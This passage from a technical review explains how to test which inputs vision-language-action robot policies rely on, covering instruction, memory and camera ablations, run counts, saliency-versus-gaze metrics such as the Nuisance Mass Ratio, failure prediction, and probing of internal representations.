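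With 20 pairs, the calculation needs 21 runs per order, or 2,688 in all, far fewer than the million or so possible combinations. For the 30 LIBERO tasks in the study, I estimate about 78,000 simulated runs for each kind of replacement.

The most important input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the tasks that differ mainly in their goals, for example, the instruction mattered most early on, and the wrist camera and proprioception became more important later. Only 37 of the 92 changes completely replaced the top input or set of inputs. In the other 55, the old and new sets overlapped, which means inputs had tied for first place. Exact ties are most likely when several inputs contribute almost nothing, so some of these changes may mean little.

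To check the rankings, Kim and Park replaced the one to five highest-ranked pairs and measured how much success fell. On this deletion test, their method scored 0.810 (higher is better), compared with 0.670 for a ranking by immediate change in action and 0.278 for a random ranking. The comparison supports closed-loop testing but is weaker evidence for Shapley values, because replacing one pair at a time in closed loop scored 0.780, not clearly different from 0.810. Replacing one pair at a time did much worse on the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-ranked pairs, but every method scored poorly there. An assessor with a limited budget could reasonably replace one pair at a time, then test combinations of inputs that might substitute for each other.

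The rankings also stayed fairly similar when the researchers replaced images with grey, blur or noise instead of an average. Rank correlations between the four versions ranged from 0.734 to 0.816. Some of this agreement is expected, because the replacements for proprioception and the instruction apparently stayed the same across versions.

The study covers one policy, in simulation, with one reference run per task and one starting arrangement of the objects. The phase boundaries are fixed in time, so they stop matching the movement if losing an input delays the robot. Because the method replaces whole camera images, the assessor still has to move the cup and the bowl separately during the phase in question.

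### Does the robot need the instruction?

A heat map of an image doesn't measure how much the robot relies on the words in its instruction. The obvious test is to delete the words, as Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did with OpenVLA-OFT in *LIBERO-Plus*. Success on LIBERO's Object tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as butter instead of alphabet soup, the robot generally still fetched the original one. They concluded that VLAs tend to ignore instructions completely. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that several policies also favor the original object, both in simulation and on real robots.

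But a policy may not learn to use the instruction if the scene already identifies the task. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure this in *RoboFollow* with scene entropy, the average uncertainty about the task that remains after seeing the starting scene. If the tasks have equal numbers of demonstrations, a scene with one possible task has an entropy of 0 bits and a scene with 16 has 4 bits. The four main LIBERO suites average 0.880 bits. Almost all of that comes from the Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene. Its entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which adds 0.83 bits to the four-suite average. Success on the other suites is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses language.

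The RoboFollow benchmark, which has 75 training tasks in six scenes, scores whether the robot attempts the right thing separately from whether it succeeds. On instructions about spatial relations, such as "to the left of", the policy π0.5 scored 99.1% for attempting the right thing when the scenes resembled those in its training. With an empty instruction it scored 16.0%, so it could not have been working mainly from the scene. But when the researchers swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction, its score fell to 45.5%. The score of a related policy, π0, fell from 98.2% to zero.

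These policies seem to treat a sentence partly as a label for a movement they have learned. Measuring only how much they rely on the instruction would not reveal this, because they rely on it heavily but don't use it as a person would. More demonstrations of the same kind did not help much. In a separate experiment on object properties, after demonstrations were doubled from 25 to 50 per task, π0.5 still scored about 55 points lower on new combinations of familiar words than on its training tasks. Guo and colleagues did not test training on more varied layouts, which might help more. In their real-robot trial, success fell from 20 of 40 attempts on training instructions to 6 of 40 on new ones, but this is only suggestive because the two sets contained different tasks.

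Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested two changes to the instruction that an assessor should always test together. They paraphrased it, which should not change the robot's behaviour, and they replaced it with the instruction for a different task while still defining success as completing the original task. They define the language share as the fraction of success lost with the wrong instruction. For OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite, it is (96.8 − 74.4)/96.8, or 23%.

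| Policy and suite | Success with correct instruction | Success with wrong instruction | Language share | Change with a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 85.6% | 2.4% | 97% | −38.0 points |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 76.0% | 0% | 100% | −36.8 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 96.8% | 74.4% | 23% | −1.0 point |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 98.0% | 96.4% | 2% | −1.6 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 100% | 0% | 100% | −10.4 points |
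| π0.5, Object | 98.0% | 32.0% | 67% | +1.0 point |
| π0.5, Goal | 97.2% | 0% | 100% | −7.2 points |

Paraphrasing the instruction hardly affects OpenVLA-OFT or π0.5 on the Object suite, but for different reasons. OpenVLA-OFT barely uses the instruction there, whereas π0.5 uses it and copes with the new wording. The original OpenVLA, by contrast, has a high language share, which is correct because a person told to do a different task would do that task. But it loses 38 points when the instruction is paraphrased, so it relies too much on the exact wording. The claim that VLAs ignore language is therefore true of some policies only on some suites.

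The language share is an upper bound, since a wrong instruction can mislead a policy that would have managed without one. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and one of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 used in the tests had changed the task, but leaving those out only reduced OpenVLA's loss on the Spatial suite from 38.0 to 35.7 points. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) provides separate support. When its instructions renamed an object and also gave its mass, OpenVLA's success fell from 81% to 49%, mostly because of the renaming, while π0.5 stayed within 5 points of its original score.

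### Does the robot use what it remembers?

Some robots store past observations or written notes and consult them later. Switching this memory off also changes the network's computation, so a drop in success doesn't show that the robot used a remembered fact. The stored history may also help by revealing past actions, as in the copycat problem.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the contents of the memory instead. Suppose the robot has seen that the cup belongs on the left-hand shelf. The assessor can swap that memory for another one of the left-hand shelf, or for one of the right-hand shelf. If the robot uses the fact, the right-hand memory should change the outcome more often than the other left-hand one. To measure how fragile the system is, the assessor also uses two controls, an exact copy of the memory and a copy whose numbers differ by the smallest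 amount the computer can store.

They applied this to a simulated task in which the robot has to remember a colour, with 388 matched pairs of runs. Exact copies changed no outcomes. The tiny numerical change altered 11.9% of outcomes, a different memory of the same colour 13.1%, and a memory of another colour 14.2%. So the outcome depended on the memory, but there was no clear sign that it depended on the colour. Most of this would not have shown up in the overall success rate. In the version with three colours, the wrong-colour memory altered 16.1% of outcomes, but the success rate changed by only 3.6 points because new successes offset most of the new failures.

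This was a weak test of the system's memory because the robot saw the colour again before it had to choose. The robot's success rate was also close to chance (34.0% with three colours), and some of the substituted memories were not intact at every decision.

Luo and colleagues built a second test, ChainBench, that requires memory. The robot sees which drawer an object is in, goes through distracting episodes, and must later choose between closed drawers that look the same whatever they contain. In 202 trials, memory raised correct choices from 53.0% to 100% and completed tasks from 39.1% to 74.3%. The remaining failures were in opening or handling. In a separate test of 401 cases, replacing the robot's memory with one of a different drawer changed every choice, while replacing it with another memory of the same drawer changed none.

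That result shows that the method can detect the use of a fact, but not that learned policies use facts, because a simple scripted program read the records and chose the drawer. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) offers more direct evidence for a learned policy. The policy chose the wrong cover when the part of its video history that showed where a red block had been covered was hidden, while hiding an irrelevant part changed nothing.

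### Cameras and body sensing

Fei and colleagues also changed what the robot sees and the starting position of its arm. The table gives success rates for three of their ten policies.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background texture | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Extra or moved objects | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
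| Camera viewpoint | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |

These losses suggest different problems. A person would make the same movement under different lighting, so a loss under new lighting suggests that the policy relies too much on appearance. A new starting pose requires a different movement, so a policy that fails may be repeating an old path instead of using what it sees. Several policies showed this contrast when the team tested the two kinds of object change separately. Adding objects reduced their performance only a little, but moving the target reduced it a lot, which suggests they had partly memorised where it usually stood.

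The losses in the last row can't be attributed to proprioception alone, because moving the arm also changes the camera images and the path the arm must take. OpenVLA receives no proprioception and still fell to 4.1%. To isolate proprioception, the assessor has to falsify the reading and leave the arm where it is. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) perturbs proprioception as a separate category. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 92.5% to 41.7% in that category, the largest loss of the five tested, though there is no common scale for comparing a false joint reading with a blurred image.

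Lu and colleagues suggest that policies come to rely too much on proprioception because training reduces error faster by using joint readings than by using images. The readings are short and precise, while the matching changes in the image may cover only a few pixels. But the readings don't include the object's position. In their comparison, policies with both inputs did 15.8% worse than policies with vision alone.

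When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the scene camera, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

Newer policies do much better on these tests. *StellaVLA* (2026), trained only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, succeeded in 74.8% of runs with a changed starting pose, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 96.2%. An assessor therefore can't assume that a new policy shares the weaknesses in the table.

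### A test matrix and the number of runs

The assessor can combine these tests in a matrix, such as the one below for a robot that must put a cup on a shelf it has seen earlier. Where a cell has two changes separated by a slash, the first should not affect a competent person's behaviour and the second should. A memory of another shelf should have no effect until the robot is ready to put the cup down.

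| Input | Reaching | Grasping | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Move the bowl / move the cup | Dim the light / turn the cup | Move the bowl / move the shelf |
| Proprioception | Falsify the reading / move the arm | Falsify the reading / move the arm | Falsify the reading / move the arm |
| Instruction | Reword it / ask for the bowl | Reword it / say to stop | Reword it / name another shelf |
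| Memory | Another shelf | Another shelf | Another view of the same shelf / another shelf |

Each change starts and ends with its phase, unless the assessor wants to study a lasting change. When a change should alter behaviour, success means doing the new task, such as fetching the bowl.

Apart from what is being tested, everything has to stay the same between the runs being compared. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found that success can depend on the starting scenes, the exact text the policy receives, and how many planned actions it executes before taking a new observation. For two small policies, deleting text that the LIBERO-Plus software had appended to most instructions raised the success rate by up to 51.7 percentage points.

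The most efficient design runs each starting scene twice, once with the change and once without. The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two outcomes differ. If q is the fraction of pairs that differ and d is the net change in success, then

n ≈ 7.85 × q / d²

pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The formula agrees with a figure from Li and colleagues, who calculated that 500 pairs with 4.2% differing could reveal a change of 2.6 points.

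| Net change to detect | 10% of pairs differ | 20% differ | 30% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 314 pairs | 628 pairs | 942 pairs |
| 10 points | 79 pairs | 157 pairs | 236 pairs |
| 20 points | Not possible | 40 pairs | 59 pairs |

The assessor can estimate the background noise by running the unchanged condition twice. This noise varies widely. Exact repeats never differed in the colour-memory task, but repeating identical instructions changed about 27% of outcomes in a separate study for ChainBench. The pairs should also cover many different scenes. When Li and colleagues allowed for differences between tasks as well as between runs, the 95% interval for the 38-point loss widened from 31–45 points to 22–53.

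The matrix contains 22 changes. Detecting a 10-point effect when 20% of pairs differ requires 157 runs per change, plus 157 unchanged runs that all the changes can share, for a total of 3,611 runs. That is practical in simulation, but would take about 60 hours on a real robot at one minute per run. It makes sense to run the whole matrix in simulation first, then repeat on the robot the changes that reduced success or moved the action by more than the specified threshold, along with a few chosen at random.

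A cell with no significant effect may not be safe. When Luo and colleagues blocked the memory in one of their memory experiments, success fell by 9.7 points over 72 pairs, but the 90% interval ran from a 7-point gain to a 26-point loss, and they left the question unresolved. If a change causes no failures in 59 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence.

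## Comparing the two and checking whether the score predicts failure

If the assessor has made the same changes for the expert and the policy, they can compare the two by subtracting the expert's shift from the policy's. Moving the bowl by 10 cm shifted the expert's reach by 0.1 cm, give or take 0.44 cm, and the evenly weighted policy's reach by 5 cm. The difference is 4.9 cm (95% interval 4.46 to 5.34 cm), well above the 1 cm threshold.

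Most published comparisons use less information. They compare a saliency map for the policy with a gaze map or a set of labels for the expert, and summarize the comparison in one score. That score can be a poor measure of how the two differ, and even an accurate score may predict failure poorly.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio needs a baseline

The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) uses labels in place of an expert:

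NMR = important image tokens in the nuisance region / all important image tokens

Zhang and colleagues rank the tokens by ISS, which blurs random sets of regions and averages the change in action. They usually count the top 10% as important. A robot with three cameras and a 16 × 16 grid of tokens for each has 768 tokens, so the top 10% is 77. If 31 of those lie on walls, reflections or distractors, the NMR is 31/77, or 0.40.

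Whether a score of 0.40 is bad depends on how much of the image is nuisance. If nuisance fills 70% of it, a map that ranked the tokens at random would score 0.70 on average, so a policy scoring 0.40 relies more on task tokens than chance would predict. If nuisance fills only 20%, 0.40 is twice the chance level.

Zhang and colleagues don't report a chance level, so their comparison of cameras is hard to interpret. At one moment in a jar-closing task, the wrist camera's NMR was between 0.02 and 0.15 under four kinds of image disturbance, and the front camera's was between 0.24 and 0.56. But a wrist camera's image shows little except the gripper and whatever is in front of it, so a random map would probably score lower on it too.

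The assessor also needs to know how much chance scores vary. With 70% nuisance and 77 independent tokens, their standard deviation would be about 0.05. But ISS works on a 7 × 7 grid, so neighbouring tokens are correlated, and the top 10% amounts to about 15 independent cells. The standard deviation is then about 0.11, and a score of 0.55 could easily occur by chance.

In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) allow for this clustering without a formula. They slide the outline of an object to other places in the image and measure how much saliency falls inside it at each position. They count the saliency as concentrated on the object only if the true position ranks in the top 5%.

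Zhang and colleagues also define the NMR in three ways. Their formal definition counts the tokens that together hold the top 10% of all importance, an appendix counts the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, and another formula takes the share of all importance that falls on nuisance. The earlier example of a policy that relies only on the cup shows how much the choice of definition matters. The cup's cell scored 100, and each of the other 48 scored 30. Suppose that 34 of those 48 cells are nuisance and that ties are broken at random.

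| Definition | NMR from the raw scores | NMR after subtracting 30 from every cell |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all importance | 0.66 | 0 |
| Cells that hold the top 10% of importance | 0.47 | 0 |
| Highest-scoring 10% of cells | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The right answer is zero because nothing in the nuisance region affects this policy. Subtracting the offset corrects the first two definitions but not the third, which always includes five cells even when only one matters. The smaller the relevant objects are, the more of those five cells fall outside them. An assessor who uses the third definition should at least leave out cells whose scores can't be distinguished from the average.

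### Comparing saliency with gaze

When the expert's gaze is available, the usual measures are the Pearson correlation and the KL divergence. Let Q be each region's share of the expert's gaze and P its share of the policy's saliency. Then

Pearson correlation = Σ(P − P̄)(Q − Q̄) / √( Σ(P − P̄)² × Σ(Q − Q̄)² )

KL divergence = Σ Q ln(Q / P)

where P̄ and Q̄ are averages over the regions.

Guo and colleagues used both the Pearson correlation and the KL divergence in their study of game-playing agents. The Pearson correlation treats a region that the agent wrongly highlights the same as one that it misses. They added the KL divergence to penalise an agent only for missing what people looked at. Saran and colleagues' coverage measure has the same aim and nearly the same formula.

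The KL divergence therefore has the same flaw as the coverage measure, because it also penalises saliency where the expert doesn't look. Suppose the expert's gaze on the cup, gripper and bowl is (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the policy's saliency is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). The divergence is 0.8 ln 2 + 0.2 ln 2 + 0 = ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the policy highlights both objects the expert looks at and weights them in the same four-to-one ratio.

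Splitting the score in two solves this:

KL divergence = mismatch within the regions the expert looked at − ln(share of saliency on those regions)

In the example, the mismatch is zero and the share is 0.5, so the whole score comes from saliency outside the expert's gaze. A policy with saliency (0.2, 0.8, 0) has a similar score, 0.83, but all of it comes from mismatch, because the policy relies too little on the cup and too much on the gripper. An assessor should report the two parts separately, because saliency outside the gaze may be on something the expert attended to without looking, while relying too little on the cup is harder to justify.

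The result can also depend mostly on the tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. For a policy with all its saliency on the cup, the divergence is 6.7 with the constant that Guo and colleagues used (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶), but 0.9 with a constant of 0.001.

The Pearson correlation has a different weakness, because regions that neither the expert nor the policy attends to can inflate it. For the original example it is 0.04, which suggests that the maps are unrelated. Adding 97 such regions of blank table raises it to 0.63, while the KL divergence stays at 0.69. Correlations are therefore comparable only between maps of the same images at the same resolution.

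### Agents that look where people look

Guo and colleagues studied agents that learned six Atari games by reinforcement learning from the score, not from demonstrations, so the study bears only indirectly on cloned policies. It was, however, an early attempt to measure whether similarity to human attention goes with better performance. In 100 images from each game, the researchers blurred one small area at a time to map what affected the agent, then compared the map with the output of a network trained to predict human gaze.

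The rise from 0.170 to 0.320 during training is more substantial than it looks, because the gaze network itself correlated at only 0.562 with recorded gaze it had not seen. The remaining difference was not mostly noise, since agents trained from different random starts produced maps that correlated with one another at 0.924.

Over the course of training, similarity to human attention correlated with the game score at 0.813, averaged over the games. Both quantities rose during training, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. This shared trend probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, because similarity to a simple map of moving objects correlated with the score at only 0.404. Comparing finished agents trained by different algorithms avoids the problem, and the average correlation in that comparison was 0.631 over five games.

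The researchers also varied the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. The maps were most human-like at 0.9, although in most games the agents scored best at 0.99. In Breakout, the agent with a factor of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, the one with 0.99 attended to the ball and the number of lives left, and the one with 0.9999 attended to the lives. People rarely look at the lives counter because they can remember how many lives they have left. Valuing later rewards somewhat more could therefore make an agent play better but make its maps less human-like. But in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, the agents with 0.9 outscored those with 0.99, by 15% and 18% respectively.

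The failures are more relevant to safety. For each of five games, Guo and colleagues collected 100 images from just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's attention was less human-like than usual at those moments, and in one example it had failed to notice an enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agent's attention was more human-like than usual. One Ms. Pac-Man agent attended to the ghost, as a person would, and ran into it anyway. An alarm triggered by less human-like attention might have helped in Montezuma's Revenge, but in the other two games it would have been less likely than usual to go off just before the agent lost a life.

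### Testing the correlation of −0.77

The main evidence that the NMR predicts failure comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of π0.5 in simulation. They fine-tuned it on 18 tasks, and it succeeded in 59% of attempts at those tasks and 24% of attempts at 23 new ones. They ran every task under five random seeds, with 25 attempts per seed. Across the 205 task-seed pairs, the correlation between success rate and NMR was −0.77.

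They had tried five cut-offs for "most important", from the top 1% to the top 20%, and chose 10% because it gave the strongest correlation. Choosing the best of five inflates the result, but probably not by much, since they report only a slightly weaker correlation at the extremes.

The seeds matter more for the precision of the estimate. Differences between seeds on the same task account for less than 1% of the variation in the published success rates, so the study has about 41 independent points instead of 205. This makes the 95% interval wider, roughly −0.87 to −0.61 instead of roughly −0.82 to −0.71, but it still excludes a weak relationship.

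A more serious worry is that unfamiliar tasks might both distort the saliency map and lower success, so that the NMR and success would correlate even if neither affected the other. Separate correlations for the seen and unseen tasks would test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them. In the published success rates, though, whether a task was seen or unseen correlates with its success at only about 0.49, so if novelty were the only link between the NMR and success, their correlation could not be stronger than that. The figure is low because success varies so much within each group. π0.5 never managed three of the tasks it had trained on, yet it succeeded in 98% of attempts to take a USB stick out of a computer, a task in the least familiar group.

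The same reasoning gives a minimum for what is left once novelty is accounted for. If r is the overall correlation and b is the correlation between novelty and success, the average correlation within the two groups must be at least

√( (r² − b²) / (1 − b²) ) = √( (0.59 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ) ≈ 0.68

in size, however strongly the NMR depends on novelty. So the split between seen and unseen tasks can't explain the result away. However, about two thirds of the variation in success within the groups comes from the seen tasks. The correlation could be strong there and weak among the unseen tasks, where a prediction would be most useful.

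Task difficulty could also explain the negative correlation between NMR and success. Tasks with small objects tend to be hard because they need precision. They also leave more of the image as nuisance, which raises the NMR expected by chance and fills the list of important pixels with irrelevant ones. These effects would produce a negative correlation even if the policy never used the background. This is easy to check because the simulator already labels the nuisance region in every frame. If the size of that region predicts success as well as the NMR does, ISS has added nothing to the prediction.

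The correlation is strong enough to suggest which tasks to examine first, but not to approve any of them. Success rates across the 41 tasks have a standard deviation of about 37 points, and predicting them from the NMR would reduce the typical error to about 23 points. All 41 data points come from a single policy, so the result doesn't show that a policy with a lower NMR is safer than one with a higher NMR.

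### Comparing policies and single attempts

In *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) fill some of these gaps by holding the tasks fixed and varying the policy. They trained policies on ten simulated manipulation tasks using pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into features. For each encoder, they compared the usual summary of the whole image with a small added layer that learns which image patches to use. They then tested the policies under new lighting and with new table textures.

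For policies built on vision transformers, the amount of attention that fell on the robot and the objects it had to handle correlated at 0.81 with success in the changed scenes. Task difficulty can't explain the result, because every policy faced the same ten tasks. Failures can't have distorted the attention maps either, because the maps came from the expert's demonstrations.

The added layer raised average success in ordinary scenes only slightly, from 63.1% to 66.4%, but on a real arm with distracting objects present, it raised success from 17.5% to 75%. Attention to the task therefore seems connected with robustness in particular, not just with better performance overall.

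The evidence is still limited because it comes from attention weights, not measured changes in action. The entropy of the attention map, which is low when attention is concentrated, predicted success slightly better than attention to the right places did, with a correlation of −0.87. Entropy doesn't measure *where* the attention is, so a policy that concentrated its attention on the bowl would score well. The added layer made attention both more concentrated and better placed, and the study can't fully separate the two.

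An assessor may also want to know whether a particular attempt will fail. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined one attention head (one of the many parallel sets of attention weights in a transformer) in π0.5. They chose the head using four attempts from one group of simulated tasks, then tested it on 44 successful and 36 failed attempts from another group.

They report the results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5.

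| Measure from the attention head | AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention per unit area on the current target, whole attempt | 0.70 |
| Attention per unit area on the current target, early in the attempt | 0.89 |
| Total attention on the current target, early in the attempt | 0.93 |
| Attention per unit area on the destination, early in the attempt | 0.55 |

The early period ended when the robot first picked something up, or after a third of the attempt if that came sooner. The destination was not yet relevant during that time, and attention to it predicted almost nothing. Too little attention to the right object distinguished the failures. The NMR counts only importance in the wrong places, so it does not detect when a robot neglects a cup, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter in practice.

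Offline scores that don't measure reliance can also correlate with success. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.831 between one such score and the success of five real-robot policies on 40 tasks, though with only five policies, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.99. If several different scores all follow general competence, a correlation with success is weak evidence that any of them measures a policy's reliance on the background.

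### When human-looking maps did not help

*Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* provides the clearest counterexample to the idea that a robust policy looks where a person would. It introduced RoboSaGA, a training method that blends random pictures into the parts of each training image that the policy's own saliency map ranks as unimportant. The researchers tried it on a policy that used only the current observation, and on a recurrent network and a diffusion policy that both used past observations as well.

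The policy without memory had the most intuitive maps. The table shows how often each policy, after training with RoboSaGA, succeeded in a simulated task where two arms pass a hammer between them.

| Policy | Usual background | New background |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 46% | 5% |
| Recurrent network | 57% | 20% |
| Diffusion policy | 89% | 58% |

This is enough to refute a general rule, but is weaker evidence than a measured correlation. The researchers judged the maps by eye from three chosen examples, and the policies differed in much more than attention. The maps also show only what affected the image encoder's features, some of which later layers may have ignored.

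Maps that look wrong to a person can still contain useful information. Across four simulated tasks and all three policies, success after ordinary training fell by 60 percentage points when the scene had a new background or distracting objects. Training with random pictures blended evenly over the whole image reduced the drop to 24 points, and using the policy's own maps to guide the blending reduced it to 14.

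The wrist camera explains one of the odd maps. When the robot was fitting a nut onto a peg, the front camera's map highlighted neither, but the wrist camera's map highlighted the peg and the hole. Comparing the expert's gaze with the front camera's map alone would have wrongly counted the peg as missed. The comparison should therefore combine the maps from all the cameras before counting anything as missed.

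### Right action, wrong evidence

Averages hide the most important case for this kind of assessment, where the robot does the right thing for the wrong reason. Finding it requires scoring the action and the evidence separately for each decision. Sun and colleagues did this in November 2026 for robots that follow spoken-style directions such as "stop beside the round table".

They assembled 7,228 moments from recorded routes. Each had an instruction, a landmark named in the instruction, the outline of that landmark in the camera images, and the correct next movements. One instruction, for example, was to turn slightly left and move towards a black chair. They gave the same moments to eight navigation models and checked whether each model's action was acceptable and whether its saliency was concentrated on the landmark.

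| | Saliency concentrated on the chair | Saliency not concentrated on the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable action | 1 model | 5 models |
| Unacceptable action | 1 model | 1 model |

Six of the eight models would pass a test of actions alone, although five of them showed no sign of having located the chair. This is not necessarily a fault, because the instruction already includes turning slightly left, and a model could choose the right action from the words and the layout of the room. To find out whether a model relies on the chair, the assessor would have to construct a scene in which the chair determines the right action, such as one with two possible paths and a chair on only one of them.

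The other cells need different responses. If a model locates the chair but still goes the wrong way, as the Ms. Pac-Man agent did with the ghost, training it to look at the chair would probably not help. If it neither locates the chair nor goes the right way, it may not have recognised the chair. Even the model that passed both tests might have highlighted the chair without using it.

Across all the moments, whether saliency was concentrated on the landmark was almost unrelated to whether the action was acceptable. Sun and colleagues made 60 comparisons, varying the model, the method of computing saliency, and whether the images were current or remembered. Saliency was concentrated on the landmark in 11% to 65% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But this rate was at most 4.6 percentage points higher for acceptable actions than for unacceptable ones, and in 32 of the 60 comparisons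 it was lower. Only two comparisons showed a statistically supported positive link. For some models, changing the method of computing saliency reversed the direction of the link.

The researchers also tested reliance directly by painting over the landmark with an average colour, doing the same to a patch of identical shape elsewhere, and comparing the changes in the model's output. The output changed reliably more for the landmark than for the other patch in only six of 23 combinations of model, output type and images, though replacing the whole image changed the output on average in all 23. Painting over a landmark leaves its outline, so the test could have missed some reliance.

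The amount of saliency on the landmark also predicted this response very poorly, with rank correlations from 0.016 to 0.182 and a median of 0.047. Most of the maps were therefore not measuring reliance, which may be the main reason saliency failed to predict good actions here. The maps came from attention and gradients, whereas ISS changes the input, so this result is not direct evidence against ISS. But it does mean that the results of Tsagkas and colleagues may not carry over to another kind of robot.

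### Checking a score before using it

An assessor who wants to use the NMR or a similar score to predict failures can test it on tasks where the outcome is already known.

1. Fix the definition, the cut-off and the chance level before looking at any outcomes. If the cut-off has to come from data, choose it on one set of tasks and test it on another.
2. Compute the score from recorded demonstrations. A robot that has already missed the cup may spend the rest of its attempt looking at the table, in which case the failure has raised the score.
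3. Predict the loss of success when the bowl or the background changes, as well as ordinary success, which can hide reliance on either.
4. Calculate the correlation separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 tasks in each group, more than the 18 and 23 in the NMR study.
5. Compare the score with cheaper predictors, such as the size of the relevant objects and the policy's ordinary success rate. It is worth computing only if it improves on them.

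A score that passes may still be a poor alarm if failures are rare. If the scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.89 allows a threshold that catches about 81% of failures and wrongly flags about 19% of successes. In Park and colleagues' study, 45% of attempts failed, so about 78% of alarms would be correct. For a robot that fails in 2% of attempts, only about 8% of alarms would be correct.

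## Looking for misalignment inside the policy's learned representations

A score that predicts failure doesn't show what is wrong with the policy. If a robot reaches for the bowl instead of the cup, its network may have failed to compute the cup's position, or may have computed it correctly but not used it. To tell these cases apart, the assessor has to examine the policy's representations, the patterns of activity inside the network that encode its inputs.

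At least two different networks could implement the policy that weights the cup and the bowl equally. In one, a middle layer holds the two positions as separate numbers, and the last layer averages them. In the other, the middle layer holds only their midpoint, and the last layer passes it on. Both networks produce the same action in every scene, so no test that changes only the inputs can distinguish them. But an engineer could repair the first by retraining its last layer. This wouldn't work for the second, because nothing after the middle layer can recover the cup's position from the midpoint.

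### Four faults and three tests

| Fault | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The layer holds only the bowl's position | A probe can't recover the cup's position once the bowl moves separately |
| Encoded poorly | The layer holds the cup's position accurately only where the demonstrations put the cup | A probe works in familiar places and fails in new ones |
| Encoded but unused | The layer holds both positions, but the next layer uses only the bowl's | A probe works everywhere, but altering the cup's number doesn't change the action |
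| Mixed with a nuisance | The layer holds only the midpoint | Moving the bowl alone shifts the probe's estimate of the cup's position, and the action shifts too |

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on the activity of one layer. To probe for the cup's position, the assessor runs the policy on several hundred scenes, records the layer's activity and the cup's true position, and fits a linear formula that predicts the position from the activity. The cup and the bowl have to move independently in these scenes, because if they always move together, the midpoint between them predicts the cup's position perfectly. When they move independently over the same range, the midpoint accounts for only half the variance in the cup's position.

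The assessor should test the probe on scenes that were not used to fit it, because a probe that reads a layer of 1,024 numbers can fit even random positions in 300 scenes. The probe should also be simple, because the image contains the cup's position and a large enough probe could find it without using anything the policy learned. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the policy's training.

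The second test compares the network's activity with and without a distractor in the scene. A large shift suggests that the network encodes the distractor together with something the policy needs, although later layers may still filter out the change.

Only the third test, which alters the activity itself, can show that the policy uses what it encodes. The assessor copies in activity from a run in which the cup was somewhere else and checks whether the gripper moves to that location. The assessor also tries a random change of the same size as a control, since almost any large disturbance will affect the action.

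### Comparing the robot's representation with a person's

Research on representational alignment asks how similar two systems' internal representations are. For robots, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, set four requirements. The robot's representation should capture everything relevant to the task, capture nothing irrelevant, take little human effort to teach, and be explainable to people. They turn most of this into a formula. If H is the person's representation of a situation and R is the robot's, then

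alignment = −min Σ ‖FᵀR − H‖² − λ × (number of dimensions in R)

where the sum is over all situations, the minimum is over all linear transformations F, and λ sets the penalty for size. The first part is in effect a linear probe, which measures how well the robot's numbers can reproduce the person's. The second part is meant to discourage irrelevant content.

Suppose the cup and the bowl can each be at −10 or +10 cm, giving four scenes, and the person represents only the cup's position.

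| What the robot represents | Error over the four scenes | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0 | −λ |
| Cup and bowl separately | 0 | −2λ |
| Midpoint | 200 | −200 − λ |
| Bowl | 400 | −400 − λ |

If the objects always stayed together, the cup, the midpoint and the bowl would all score −λ.

The formula also can't detect a feature that is encoded but unused, because it doesn't include the robot's actions. A network that encodes the positions of both the cup and the bowl scores −2λ whichever one its last layer uses. The size penalty is a crude substitute for relevance, since two copies of the cup's position would also score −2λ.

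Applying the formula is harder still, because nobody can record H directly. Bobu and colleagues found few studies measuring anything similar. In one, features a person had taught the robot one at a time produced a third as much error as raw observations, but the advantage disappeared when the features were noisy.

### Is the feature missing or badly learned?

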